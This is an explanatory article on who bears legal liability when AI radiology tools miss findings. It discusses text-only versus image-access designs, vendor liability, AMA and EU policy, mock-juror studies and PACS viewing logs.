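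The strongest argument for letting clinicians rely on AI interpretations without seeing the images is the comparison with an automated blood count. Doctors have no duty to verify a blood count, and nobody thinks the machine needs a medical license, but a laboratory tests the machine regularly and takes responsibility for the results. The comparison fits fairly well when an AI answers one well-tested question, as LumineticsCore does for diabetic eye disease. It doesn't fit an unsigned draft that covers a hundred possible findings, and a clinician who treats such a draft like a radiologist's signed report would have trouble finding a court case that supports doing so.

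### One missed cancer under three designs

We can compare three versions of the earlier case of the smoker with the hidden tumor. For simplicity, in all three a radiologist signs the AI's draft and both doctors have the same access to the X-ray. In the first, the design is text-only, so neither doctor can see the X-ray. In the second, both could open it but don't. In the third, both look at it and miss the cancer.

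| Defendant | Text only | Images available but unopened | Images reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating clinician | Relied on a service that nobody could check | Should have looked, given the symptoms | Misread the X-ray |
| Reading doctor | Signed without interpreting the scan | Signed without interpreting the scan | Missed a tumor that a competent radiologist would have seen |
| Hospital | Bought or set up an unsafe service | Failed to supervise or train its doctors | Pays for its employees' negligence |
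| AI company | Sold a product that missed the tumor and prevented a check | Sold a product that missed the tumor | Sold a product that missed the tumor and misled the doctors |

The radiologist who signs the report is the most exposed to liability under both of the first two designs. Few expert witnesses would say that a competent radiologist signs a report without interpreting the images. Lack of access is a weak defense, because the radiologist could have refused to sign. If the radiologist did have access, the hospital's computer logs will probably show that nobody opened the scan, or that the radiologist had it open for only a few seconds.

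If the radiologist did look at the images, the patient's claim is much less certain. Radiologists miss visible abnormalities every day without being negligent, so the patient needs an expert to say that a competent reader would have seen this one. The AI's mistake may help the defense, since a tumor that both a person and a well-tested program missed was probably subtle. However, the Cologne experiment suggests that the AI's answer may have led the radiologist to miss a tumor they would have found alone. The experiment is therefore evidence against the AI company as well as the doctor.

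The strongest claim against the family doctor has little to do with the images, because the doctor knew about the cough and weight loss under every design. If the standard of care required a CT scan for a smoker with those symptoms, the doctor should have ordered one even after reading "clear lungs", whether a person or an AI wrote it.

The patient can also claim that the family doctor should have opened the X-ray, but this claim is weaker because the patient must prove that looking would have helped. The House of Lords considered a similar problem in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997). A doctor negligently failed to attend a child with breathing trouble, but said that she would not have inserted a breathing tube even if she had come. The claim failed because competent doctors might have made the same choice. A family doctor could likewise argue that most family doctors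 would not have noticed a faint shadow behind the collarbone. The doctor would probably win on this point if an expert thought that 30% would have seen it, but would probably lose if the tumor was large enough that nearly anyone would have noticed it.

By the same reasoning, a family doctor who looked at the scan and noticed nothing abnormal is in a reasonably good legal position. A court would compare them with other family doctors, not with radiologists, unless they had taken on interpreting the scan. Their position is much worse if they noticed the shadow, deferred to the AI's text and told no one.

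A hospital is usually liable for its employees' negligence, whether or not they can see the images. This is called vicarious liability. *Artificial Intelligence and Liability in Medicine* explains that some courts extend it to doctors who aren't employees, especially in emergency departments, where patients choose the hospital and not the doctor. A hospital can also be liable for its own negligence. It has a duty to provide safe equipment and train staff to use it, and legal experts have suggested that this duty extends to vetting AI. For example, the paper says that a hospital with many older patients could be liable for using blood-pressure software trained mostly on young, healthy people. Under the text-only design, the patient's lawyer would ask why the hospital bought a service whose mistakes its doctors had no way to find.

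Radiologists and treating clinicians often have different access to the images. When the treating clinician receives only text, the legal risk depends heavily on whether a radiologist has read the scan. A family doctor who receives a signed report from a radiologist who interpreted the full study has the usual protection of relying on a colleague. If no radiologist reads the scan and the ward receives an unsigned draft, the treating clinician has nobody to rely on.

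### Whether having the images creates a duty to open them

Whether a doctor with access to an X-ray has a duty to look at it depends mostly on what others in the same position do, because doctors' own practice largely sets the standard of care. In the Zurich survey, nearly all of the neurologists, surgeons and other specialists said they always or usually review the images. A neurosurgeon there who operated based on the report alone would have trouble calling that normal practice. Most family doctors could probably call relying on the report normal, because few of their colleagues open the scans.

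Courts occasionally require more than the profession does. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Washington Supreme Court found two ophthalmologists negligent for not giving a young patient a simple eye-pressure test for glaucoma, although the profession didn't recommend it for people under 40. The test was inexpensive and harmless, and could have saved the patient's sight. Other courts have rarely followed the decision, but a patient's lawyer could make the same argument about a scan that the clinician could easily have opened.

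The strength of the argument depends on what opening the image would achieve. The occasional reader from the earlier example catches 20 hidden errors by opening all 1,000 X-rays, at a minute each. If one such error in 20 would otherwise cause serious harm, that is about 17 hours of work for each serious harm prevented. This seems well worth doing, even with the 19 false challenges. But the figures assume that 5% of reports contain an error. If only 0.5% did, preventing one serious harm would take about 170 hours and produce roughly 200 false challenges. A duty for occasional readers to open every image would then be hard to justify, though it would still make sense to open the image when the report doesn't fit the patient.

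Access also lets the company argue that the doctor had the last chance to catch the error and didn't take it. This argument resembles the learned intermediary doctrine in US law, under which a manufacturer of drugs or many medical devices generally meets its duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient. Product labels help prepare this defense. Under the clearance file for Aidoc's CT tool, for example, the clinician who gets the alert is responsible for viewing the full images.

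The defense has limits because a later mistake by someone else usually excuses the first wrongdoer only if it was unforeseeable, and automation bias is now easy to foresee. A company that advertises how much faster doctors will work with its drafts also can't easily claim that it expected them to search every scan as thoroughly as before. In many US states, a jury would probably divide the blame between the company and the doctor.

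Avoiding liability is a poor reason for a doctor to choose a text-only service. If the doctor doesn't have the images, the company can't claim that the doctor had a last chance to catch the error, and the doctor can't misread them. But *Artificial Intelligence and Liability in Medicine* warns that physicians can be liable for deciding to use an improper AI system in their own practice, so a family doctor who picked the service would be replacing one claim with another. An employed doctor who had no say in the purchase has a better defense. In either case, withholding the images only changes who pays for the missed cancer, and it makes the cancer less likely to be found in time.

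### When the maker accepts liability

If nobody is going to look at the image, the company that makes the AI could agree to accept liability. Michael Abràmoff, the eye specialist who founded Digital Diagnostics, the maker of LumineticsCore, has long argued for this. "We see liability as essential," he said in the American Medical Association's *Why health care AI can’t replace medicine’s human component*, comparing the software's responsibility for a diagnosis with a doctor's. The association, the largest US physicians' group, has a policy that developers of autonomous AI must accept liability for problems "arising directly from system failure or misdiagnosis". Digital Diagnostics says it is aligned with this policy.

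The arrangement makes sense for this product. The company chose the camera, tested the software and wrote the rules for rejecting bad photographs, while the family doctor only receives the result and may be unable to interpret a retinal photograph. If the company pays for mistakes, it has a reason to prevent them. The makers of draft-report software seem less likely to make a similar offer, because their products require a radiologist to check and sign each report.

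The terms of liability are much less clear than the principle. Digital Diagnostics (2023) announced a paper on liability, regulation and costs that Abràmoff wrote with experts from Stanford and Harvard, and presented liability as a way to widen access to good technology. In another statement, the company welcomed the AMA's recommendation that developers of autonomous AI assume liability. Neither announcement includes contract wording, a payment limit or a list of exclusions, and no public copy of the company's agreement with clinics has surfaced. The claim that the company accepts liability by contract therefore rests on its own position and on secondary reports.

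The wording of the company's promise matters because most harmful errors won't be malfunctions. The device's main trial implies that a few of the patients it tells to return in a year already have the disease, even though the software is performing as its tests predicted. A promise to cover "misdiagnosis" should include these patients, but a promise to cover "system failure" might exclude them all. Neither is likely to cover a patient who is correctly referred but never sees the specialist, or one who goes blind from a condition the software doesn't look for. A clinic should also find out whether the company pays the clinic's legal costs, and whether the promise still applies if staff used the wrong camera.

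A court would need a standard for judging an AI that clears patients by itself. The nearest precedent may be *Penney v East Kent Health Authority*, an English case about three women who developed cervical cancer after screeners had reported their smear tests as negative. The screeners weren't doctors, and they sorted slides rather than making diagnoses. The Court of Appeal upheld a finding of negligence because a screener should pass a smear as normal only when absolutely confident that it is. ChestLink's maker describes a similar standard for its software, which it says clears an X-ray only with high confidence that nothing is wrong.

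Legislatures could also take these claims out of the courts. *Artificial Intelligence and Liability in Medicine* suggests a fund, similar to the US program for vaccine injuries, that would charge a fee for each patient an algorithm affects and compensate people regardless of who was at fault. Patients would then not have to explain an opaque model. But in Florida's similar fund for birth injuries, disputes over who qualifies have led to duplicate lawsuits.

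### What the American Medical Association wants

The American Medical Association (AMA) has held for years that developers should carry more risk. MedTech Dive reported the AMA's view, in an earlier policy, that developers were best placed to manage liability for system failure or misdiagnosis. In its response to the White House's AI plan, the AMA said fear of liability makes physicians hesitate to adopt AI. Jesse Ehrenfeld, a former AMA president, told TechNation that placing all the liability on the end user "seems misguided", because the cause will often lie with the developer or whoever bought the technology.

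On 29 October 2026, the AMA published a more detailed framework, which it presents as a call for clear accountability. Muoio (2026), in *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong*, writes that it builds on the AMA's recent guidance for organizations that use clinical AI. The framework assigns separate responsibilities to physicians, developers and the organizations that deploy the tools, according to Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*. Doctors, in the association's view, should not have to be the safeguard against AI errors when they have so little control over how companies build the tools and how hospitals introduce them. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, notes that the framework also targets the indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts.

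Bettelheim reports that two weeks later the association went further and asked for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient despite being used as intended. AI companies would have to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. A hospital, insurer or vendor that requires doctors to use a particular product would be responsible for the harmful errors that result.

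The October framework is mainly about control, so it applies well to a doctor who can't influence which images the hospital's system displays. In November, the AMA gave the example of an AI that makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, which the physician may be unable to verify. A missing X-ray is a similar problem. An earlier AMA policy, on AI that can't explain its results, reflected the same concern. According to Hearing Review's *AMA adopts new policy for transparency in AI tools for medical care*, the report behind that policy warned that clinicians may feel compelled to act on information whose accuracy they can't assess.

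The phrase "as intended" could be the most important part of the proposal. Detection software is meant for use while a clinician interprets the images, so the protection should not apply to a radiologist who never opened the X-ray. A family doctor who followed the instructions for an autonomous product would be protected without seeing the image. If legislatures adopted the AMA's wording, whether a doctor had to look would depend largely on the product's instructions, and companies would have a strong reason to write "the physician must review all images" into all of them. The law would have to cover cases where a hospital's system makes that instruction impossible to follow.

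If doctors were protected from liability, patients would also need to be able to claim against an AI company that is liable and insured. Under current US product liability law, the company may not be liable. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies that design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does. Given the obstacles NSO lists, injured patients will probably still find many of these cases hard to win.

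No AI developer or patients' lawyer appears to have replied directly to the November proposal. Hospitals generally support making developers and vendors monitor how the systems perform, arguing that flaws in a "black box" are hard for a hospital to spot. AdvaMed, the trade group for device makers, wants the FDA to keep its current methods for evaluating generative AI and to avoid monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Both the hospitals and AdvaMed were commenting on regulation, and neither addressed who should compensate a patient.

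### The European Union's new rule

The European Union has already decided to hold companies liable, as the AMA is asking US legislatures to do, but without shielding doctors. Its new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software, whether it runs in the hospital or on a remote server. A manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product even if it was not careless.

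The directive largely prevents the company from using the last-chance argument against the patient. If a defect in the AI and a doctor's failure to look at the X-ray together caused the harm, the company can't reduce what it owes the patient by blaming the doctor. It may be able to recover some of the money from the hospital later, depending on national law. A contract can't exclude or limit the company's liability to the patient, so an indemnification clause only affects how the businesses share the cost.

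The patient still has to prove a defect, and one missed cancer isn't enough. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, given how the company presents it and how people will foreseeably use it. A program that detects 90% of lung tumors may not be defective when it misses one, if the company clearly states that rate. If a company sells draft reports for quick checking, giving the reader no way to see the scan looks more like a defect, however accurate the program is.

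Proving a defect should be easier in the EU than in the United States. A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence and must presume a defect if the company refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. The AI Act's requirement for human oversight could become such a rule, but it won't apply to medical devices until August 2028. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the patient may only need to show that a defect was likely.

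Each country's law still governs claims against doctors and hospitals. In 2025, the European Commission dropped a separate proposal that would have made it easier to bring fault-based claims over AI. Software that companies placed on the market before 9 December 2026 stays under the previous directive, from 1985, and lawyers have long disputed whether it covers software. For the next few years, two patients with the same kind of missed tumor could have different rights because their hospitals bought different versions of the program.

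## How jurors judge doctors who checked the image

In US negligence trials, jurors without medical training usually decide whether a doctor met the standard of care. Most malpractice claims settle before trial, and those that don't can take years, so researchers have presented invented cases to mock jurors. The two most relevant experiments come from a team that includes Michael Bernstein and Grayson Baird of Brown University. Both describe a radiologist who looked at the scan and missed something.

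### When the AI found what the radiologist missed

The first experiment, published in NEJM AI in 2025, had 1,334 US participants. Of these, 652 read about a stroke patient whose radiologist missed bleeding in the brain, and 682 read about a patient who died after a radiologist missed a cancer in the chest. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the case. Everyone then answered one question, which Xi and Shroff (2025) quote in *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*: "Did the radiologist meet their duty of care to the patient?" An answer of "no" counted as siding with the plaintiff.

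AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided with the plaintiff in each version:

| Version of the case | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its "clear" results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, and 50% of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

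When the AI had flagged the abnormality, support for the plaintiff was about 17 percentage points higher than without AI for the brain bleed and about 14 points higher for the cancer. When the AI had missed it too, support was slightly lower than without AI, but the differences could be due to chance. An AI that misses the same abnormality therefore seems to give the radiologist little legal protection.

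Telling participants about the AI's error rate helped the radiologist in the brain bleed case. Support for the plaintiff fell by 24 points when they learned that half of the AI's alarms were false, and by 16 when they learned that 1% of its "clear" results were wrong. In the cancer case, support fell by only 6 and 7 points, which could easily be chance with about 136 people in each group. The researchers suggest that participants may have seen the two illnesses and their outcomes differently.

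Bernstein's explanation, in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), is that people tend to think AI "is magic and gets everything perfect", and an error rate reminds them that it isn't. This fits the 50% figure well, but a 1% error rate should make the AI look almost perfect. Participants may instead have reasoned that the bleed must have been hard to see if such a reliable program also missed it. Testing a 20% error rate could separate the two explanations. It should help the radiologist more than the 1% rate if people mainly need a reminder that AI is fallible, and less if they are judging how hard the bleed was to see.

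The 1% figure could also mislead a jury, for the same reason that a low error rate among cleared X-rays can hide a poor system. Suppose 30 of 1,000 patients have a brain bleed, and the AI clears 930 patients, including 10 with a bleed. Only about 1% of its "clear" results are wrong, but it has missed a third of the bleeds. In a real trial, the radiologist's lawyer would want to present the 1% error rate, while the patient's lawyer would want to present the share of bleeds missed.

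### Reading the scan twice

The team's second experiment, published in Nature Health on 10 March 2026, tested whether the way a radiologist uses the AI affects blame. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes the case. A 50-year-old arrives at an emergency department with signs of a stroke. Before giving a drug that can make bleeding worse, the treating doctor needs a CT scan to rule out a brain bleed. The AI correctly flags the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reports no bleed. The patient gets the drug and suffers irreversible brain damage.

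In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, already knowing that the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it without the AI, then again after seeing the flag, and reached the same wrong conclusion both times. Of the 142 participants given the single-read version, 106 (74.7%) sided with the plaintiff against the radiologist, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) given the double-read version. The difference calculated from these counts is 21.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11 to 33.

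The double-read figure is close to the 56.3% from the earlier experiment's version without AI. The researchers conclude that reading twice can offset the penalty for disagreeing with a correct AI. The comparison between experiments is rough because they used different groups of people. The difference between one read and two is much more reliable because people were randomly assigned to those conditions.

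The study did not investigate why the second read helped. The radiologist in the case rejected the AI's finding, so Carey can't be right when he writes in *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* that jurors penalized doctors who seemed to rubber-stamp an AI finding. Participants may have given credit for forming an opinion before the AI's answer arrived, or for looking again. The double-read version had both features, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

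If jurors value a second look, radiologists only need to go back to the scans on which they disagree with the AI. If jurors instead value an independent first opinion, radiologists have to read every scan before seeing the AI's result, and draft reports would save much less time. In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein calls this a trade-off between reading time and liability that each practice must settle for itself.

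Virtual Radiologic, a company whose radiologists read scans remotely, avoids most of the extra reading. Its chief medical officer, Ben Strong, told Carey that the AI's output is used only after the radiologist has signed the report, so that it can't bias the first reading. A second radiologist looks at the case only if the report and the AI disagree, then sends it back to the first, who decides whether to correct the report. This resembles the double read in the experiment, though nobody has tested it on mock jurors.

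Strong also estimates that the average radiologist faces at least one malpractice claim per 100,000 studies, or about one every seven years. Very few second looks will therefore matter in court, so a hospital would need to justify them mainly by how well they protect patients from errors.

### What this means for access to the image

The radiologist had the images in every version of both experiments. In eight of the ten groups in the 2025 experiment, at least half of the participants still sided with the plaintiff, so having looked at the scan is a weak defense when the abnormality was visible. Because neither experiment asked participants to judge a treating clinician or a doctor who had received only text, they can't show whether giving a doctor the images raises or lowers the blame for a missed finding.

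Jurors might forgive a family doctor who received only the words "clear lungs" and couldn't check them, or they might think it reckless to rely on a service that doesn't provide the image. Researchers could test this by reusing the earlier case of the smoker with the hidden tumor and varying only whether the family doctor had no X-ray, had one but didn't open it, or looked at it and saw nothing abnormal.

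The experiments also leave out the kind of error for which the image matters most. A radiologist who signs an AI draft that omits a pneumothorax makes the same error as the AI. In the 2025 experiment, when both missed the abnormality, the AI's miss neither helped nor hurt the radiologist much. The 2026 experiment tested only cases in which the AI correctly flagged the abnormality, and AJMC notes that nobody knows whether a double read reduces liability when the AI also misses it.

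A doctor with the scan can reject a nodule that the AI seems to have fabricated, but if the nodule turns out to be real, jurors will probably judge that doctor more harshly than if there had been no AI. "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you," Baird said in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. It is therefore legally safest for radiologists to accept doubtful alarms and order more tests, which costs money and worries patients. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a survey of 65 radiologists who used AI to look for brain bleeds, 32.3% reported concern about their legal position when they overrode it. Even if a hospital gives its doctors every image, it could lose part of the benefit because they are afraid to act on what they see.

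Participants also responded individually to short written cases. As Xi and Shroff point out, real jurors get far more detail. They hear experts from both sides and may be shown the bleed on the scan, which could make almost any miss look careless. They must also reach a verdict together, which could enlarge the effect of a double read. If 12 people were drawn at random from the single-read group, there is a 94% chance that at least seven would initially favor the plaintiff, compared with 47% for the double-read group. If juries usually adopt the view of their initial majority, a 22-point difference between individuals in the two groups could become a much larger difference between verdicts.

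Many countries don't use juries for malpractice cases. In Germany, judges rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues asked US and German adults and 248 German physicians about a cancer patient harmed after receiving chemotherapy. When the AI had recommended the standard dose, all three groups considered a doctor who rejected the advice less reasonable than one who accepted it. On a seven-point scale, the physicians gave an average rating of 5.31 to the doctor who rejected it and 6.03 to the one who accepted it. When the AI had recommended a nonstandard dose, accepting and rejecting it got similar ratings. American laypeople are therefore not the only ones who penalize doctors for overruling AI, although choosing a dose is a different task from checking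 a scan.

### Control without the time to use it

In a March 2025 article in JAMA Health Forum, Shefali Patil, Christopher Myers and Yemeng Lu-Myers argue that hospitals are asking the impossible of doctors who use AI, because doctors must know when to trust the software and when to overrule it, and risk blame for either mistake. Texas McCombs' *Who's to Blame When AI Makes a Medical Error?* reports that the researchers predict liability will depend on whom society considers at fault. Society will probably blame the doctor. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025) reports that the article cites research in which people consistently saw physicians as more liable than healthcare organizations, AI vendors or regulators. In the survey *Public vs physician views of liability for artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), 66.0% of the US public and 57.3% of physicians said the physician should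 be responsible for an error made with medical AI.

One reason may be that the doctor seems to be in control. Patil disputes that impression in Texas McCombs' *Guiding Doctors in the Age of AI*, pointing out that doctors don't control which systems their hospital buys. But in experiments reported in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes* (Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues, 2024), people blamed the human more for an autonomous machine's mistakes when the machine had a manual mode, even if the human had no time or ability to use it.

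One case in *The Illusion of Control* (Dinerstein, 2024) involved an AI radiologist that mistook an early cancer for healthy tissue, and the patient died. Participants blamed the human operator more when the system had a manual override. They still held the manufacturer or hospital more liable than the operator, but the override narrowed the difference. This ranking is the reverse of the one Patil and colleagues cite, probably because the AI in these cases worked autonomously and nobody expected the operator to check every result.

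In a further experiment, 454 Americans judged an accident in which a self-driving car injured a child. When the car had a manual mode, participants saw the human as more of a cause of the accident and found it easier to imagine that the human could have prevented it. Both beliefs were associated with more blame. The effect of the manual mode remained when participants learned that the AI generally made fewer mistakes than people.

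Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found a similar pattern in four experiments about bank loans. When the cause of a mistake was unclear, participants rated a human who had worked with an AI 7 to 14 points more responsible, out of 100, than a human who had worked with another person. The AI seemed to them less free to make its own choices, so they saw the human as the one who could have decided differently. The size of the effect may not carry over to medicine, where professional duties are clearer than in an imaginary lending team.

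For a doctor, a link to the X-ray can work like the manual mode. Suppose an emergency doctor receives 60 AI interpretations in a shift, each with a link. Studying every X-ray for a minute would take an hour, which the hospital has not set aside. The doctor opens a few, and one of the others shows a pneumothorax that the AI omitted. A juror can easily picture the doctor clicking on that link. The link then increases the doctor's share of the blame without protecting the patient much. It probably also reduces the AI company's share, so the company has a reason to include it even if no one has time to use it.

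The double-read experiment seems to point the other way, since the radiologist who made more use of the images got less blame. In a related 2026 study reported by Cambridge Judge Business School, people held the hospital more responsible when care went wrong, and were more likely to consider legal action, if AI had been involved than if only a doctor had. They reacted less strongly when the doctor had made an independent assessment and worked the AI's input into it than when the doctor had only overseen the AI or reviewed its output. However, that study measured blame of the hospital, not of the doctor.

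These findings are compatible if blame depends on how doctors use the control they have. The operators in the manual-mode experiments never took over, while the radiologist in the double-read version clearly examined the scan. Hospitals that give clinicians images to protect them from blame should therefore also give them time to read them. Even then, the protection is limited, since 53% of the mock jurors still sided against a radiologist who had read the scan twice.

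### What a viewing record can prove

The mock jurors read that the radiologist had interpreted the scan twice, but in a real case the radiologist would have to prove it. PACS can help because it typically keeps an audit trail, a log of which account opened which images and when. IADC's *Hidden Gems Digital Evidence for Defending MedMal Claims*, a paper from an association of defense lawyers, notes that attorneys now routinely seek electronic evidence, including in malpractice cases.

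Suppose the log for a head CT shows that a radiologist opened the scan at 2:10, saved a first impression at 2:13, received the AI's result at 2:14, reopened the scan at 2:15 and signed the report at 2:17. This is good evidence of an independent reading followed by a second look. If the AI's result had arrived at 2:09, the log would not show that the radiologist had read the scan without the AI. Draft-report systems usually have this problem, because the draft is ready before the radiologist opens the scan. To record an independent reading, a hospital would have to hold back the draft until the radiologist had saved a first impression.

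No published verdict or insurer's data from 2025 or 2026 appears to involve a viewing record in a dispute over an AI interpretation. Cases that don't seem to have involved AI show how each side can use such a record. ACR Bulletin, a publication of the American College of Radiology, describes a radiologist who reported a bruise on a patient's scalp but allegedly missed bleeding inside the skull. The patient died. During settlement talks, the plaintiff's lawyer subpoenaed a record of every keystroke the radiologist had made in PACS on the day of the scan. It showed a total of 6 minutes. The initial parties settled for $2 million.

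It isn't clear how much the log contributed to that settlement, and 6 minutes is not obviously careless. In the experiment by Acosta and colleagues, the median time to read and report a chest CT, which has more anatomy to search than a head CT, was about 7 minutes with a draft and 10 without. A jury would need to know how long the radiologist and their colleagues usually spent on a normal head CT.

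In a case described by the malpractice insurer ProAssurance, a record of who had viewed an X-ray helped a radiologist's defense. A patient died after developing a pneumothorax. The radiologist had documented a call to the healthcare team about the critical finding, and the PACS log showed that an interventional radiologist involved in the patient's care had viewed the chest X-ray. The plaintiff could not show that the first radiologist had contributed to the death and dropped the claim against them. The same log could have hurt the interventional radiologist, because it was evidence that they knew about the pneumothorax. Treating clinicians who open an X-ray take on a similar risk if they do not act on a finding they must have seen.

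A viewing record is limited evidence for either side. It can show that a scan was on the screen for four minutes, but not that the radiologist spent three of them on the phone, which part of the image they examined, or whether an abnormality was easy to see. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists navigate perilous malpractice trends* describes a lawsuit over a CT scan on which a radiologist had not reported a bone lesion that later proved to be cancer. The plaintiff's expert called the lesion obvious, while the defense argued it was obvious only in hindsight. Both sides accepted that the radiologist had read the scan, so a log of the reading would have added little.

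When AI is used, the log is more useful alongside a record of what the software showed and when. According to *Radiologist burnout*, some institutions permanently keep the AI's findings on the images in PACS. A plaintiff's lawyer could then show jurors the mark that the radiologist rejected, as in the version of the 2025 experiment that was worst for the defense. If the hospital has also kept the AI's past results, the defense could reply with the number of false marks the software made that month.

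Hospitals may not keep logs as long as they keep the images. LawFuel's *Beyond the Hospital* puts the federal minimum for keeping audit data at six years, though many hospitals keep it until their state's deadline for malpractice claims, which can be up to 15 years for children. If a hospital deletes the log before that deadline, a radiologist who read a child's scan before seeing the AI's result may have no way to prove it.

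A log of the whole shift can also support a doctor who had the images but too little time to study them. If the log shows that a radiologist read 160 CT scans in eight hours, each scan got an average of 3 minutes, including the report. The patient's lawyer may call that careless, but the radiologist's lawyer can ask who set the schedule.
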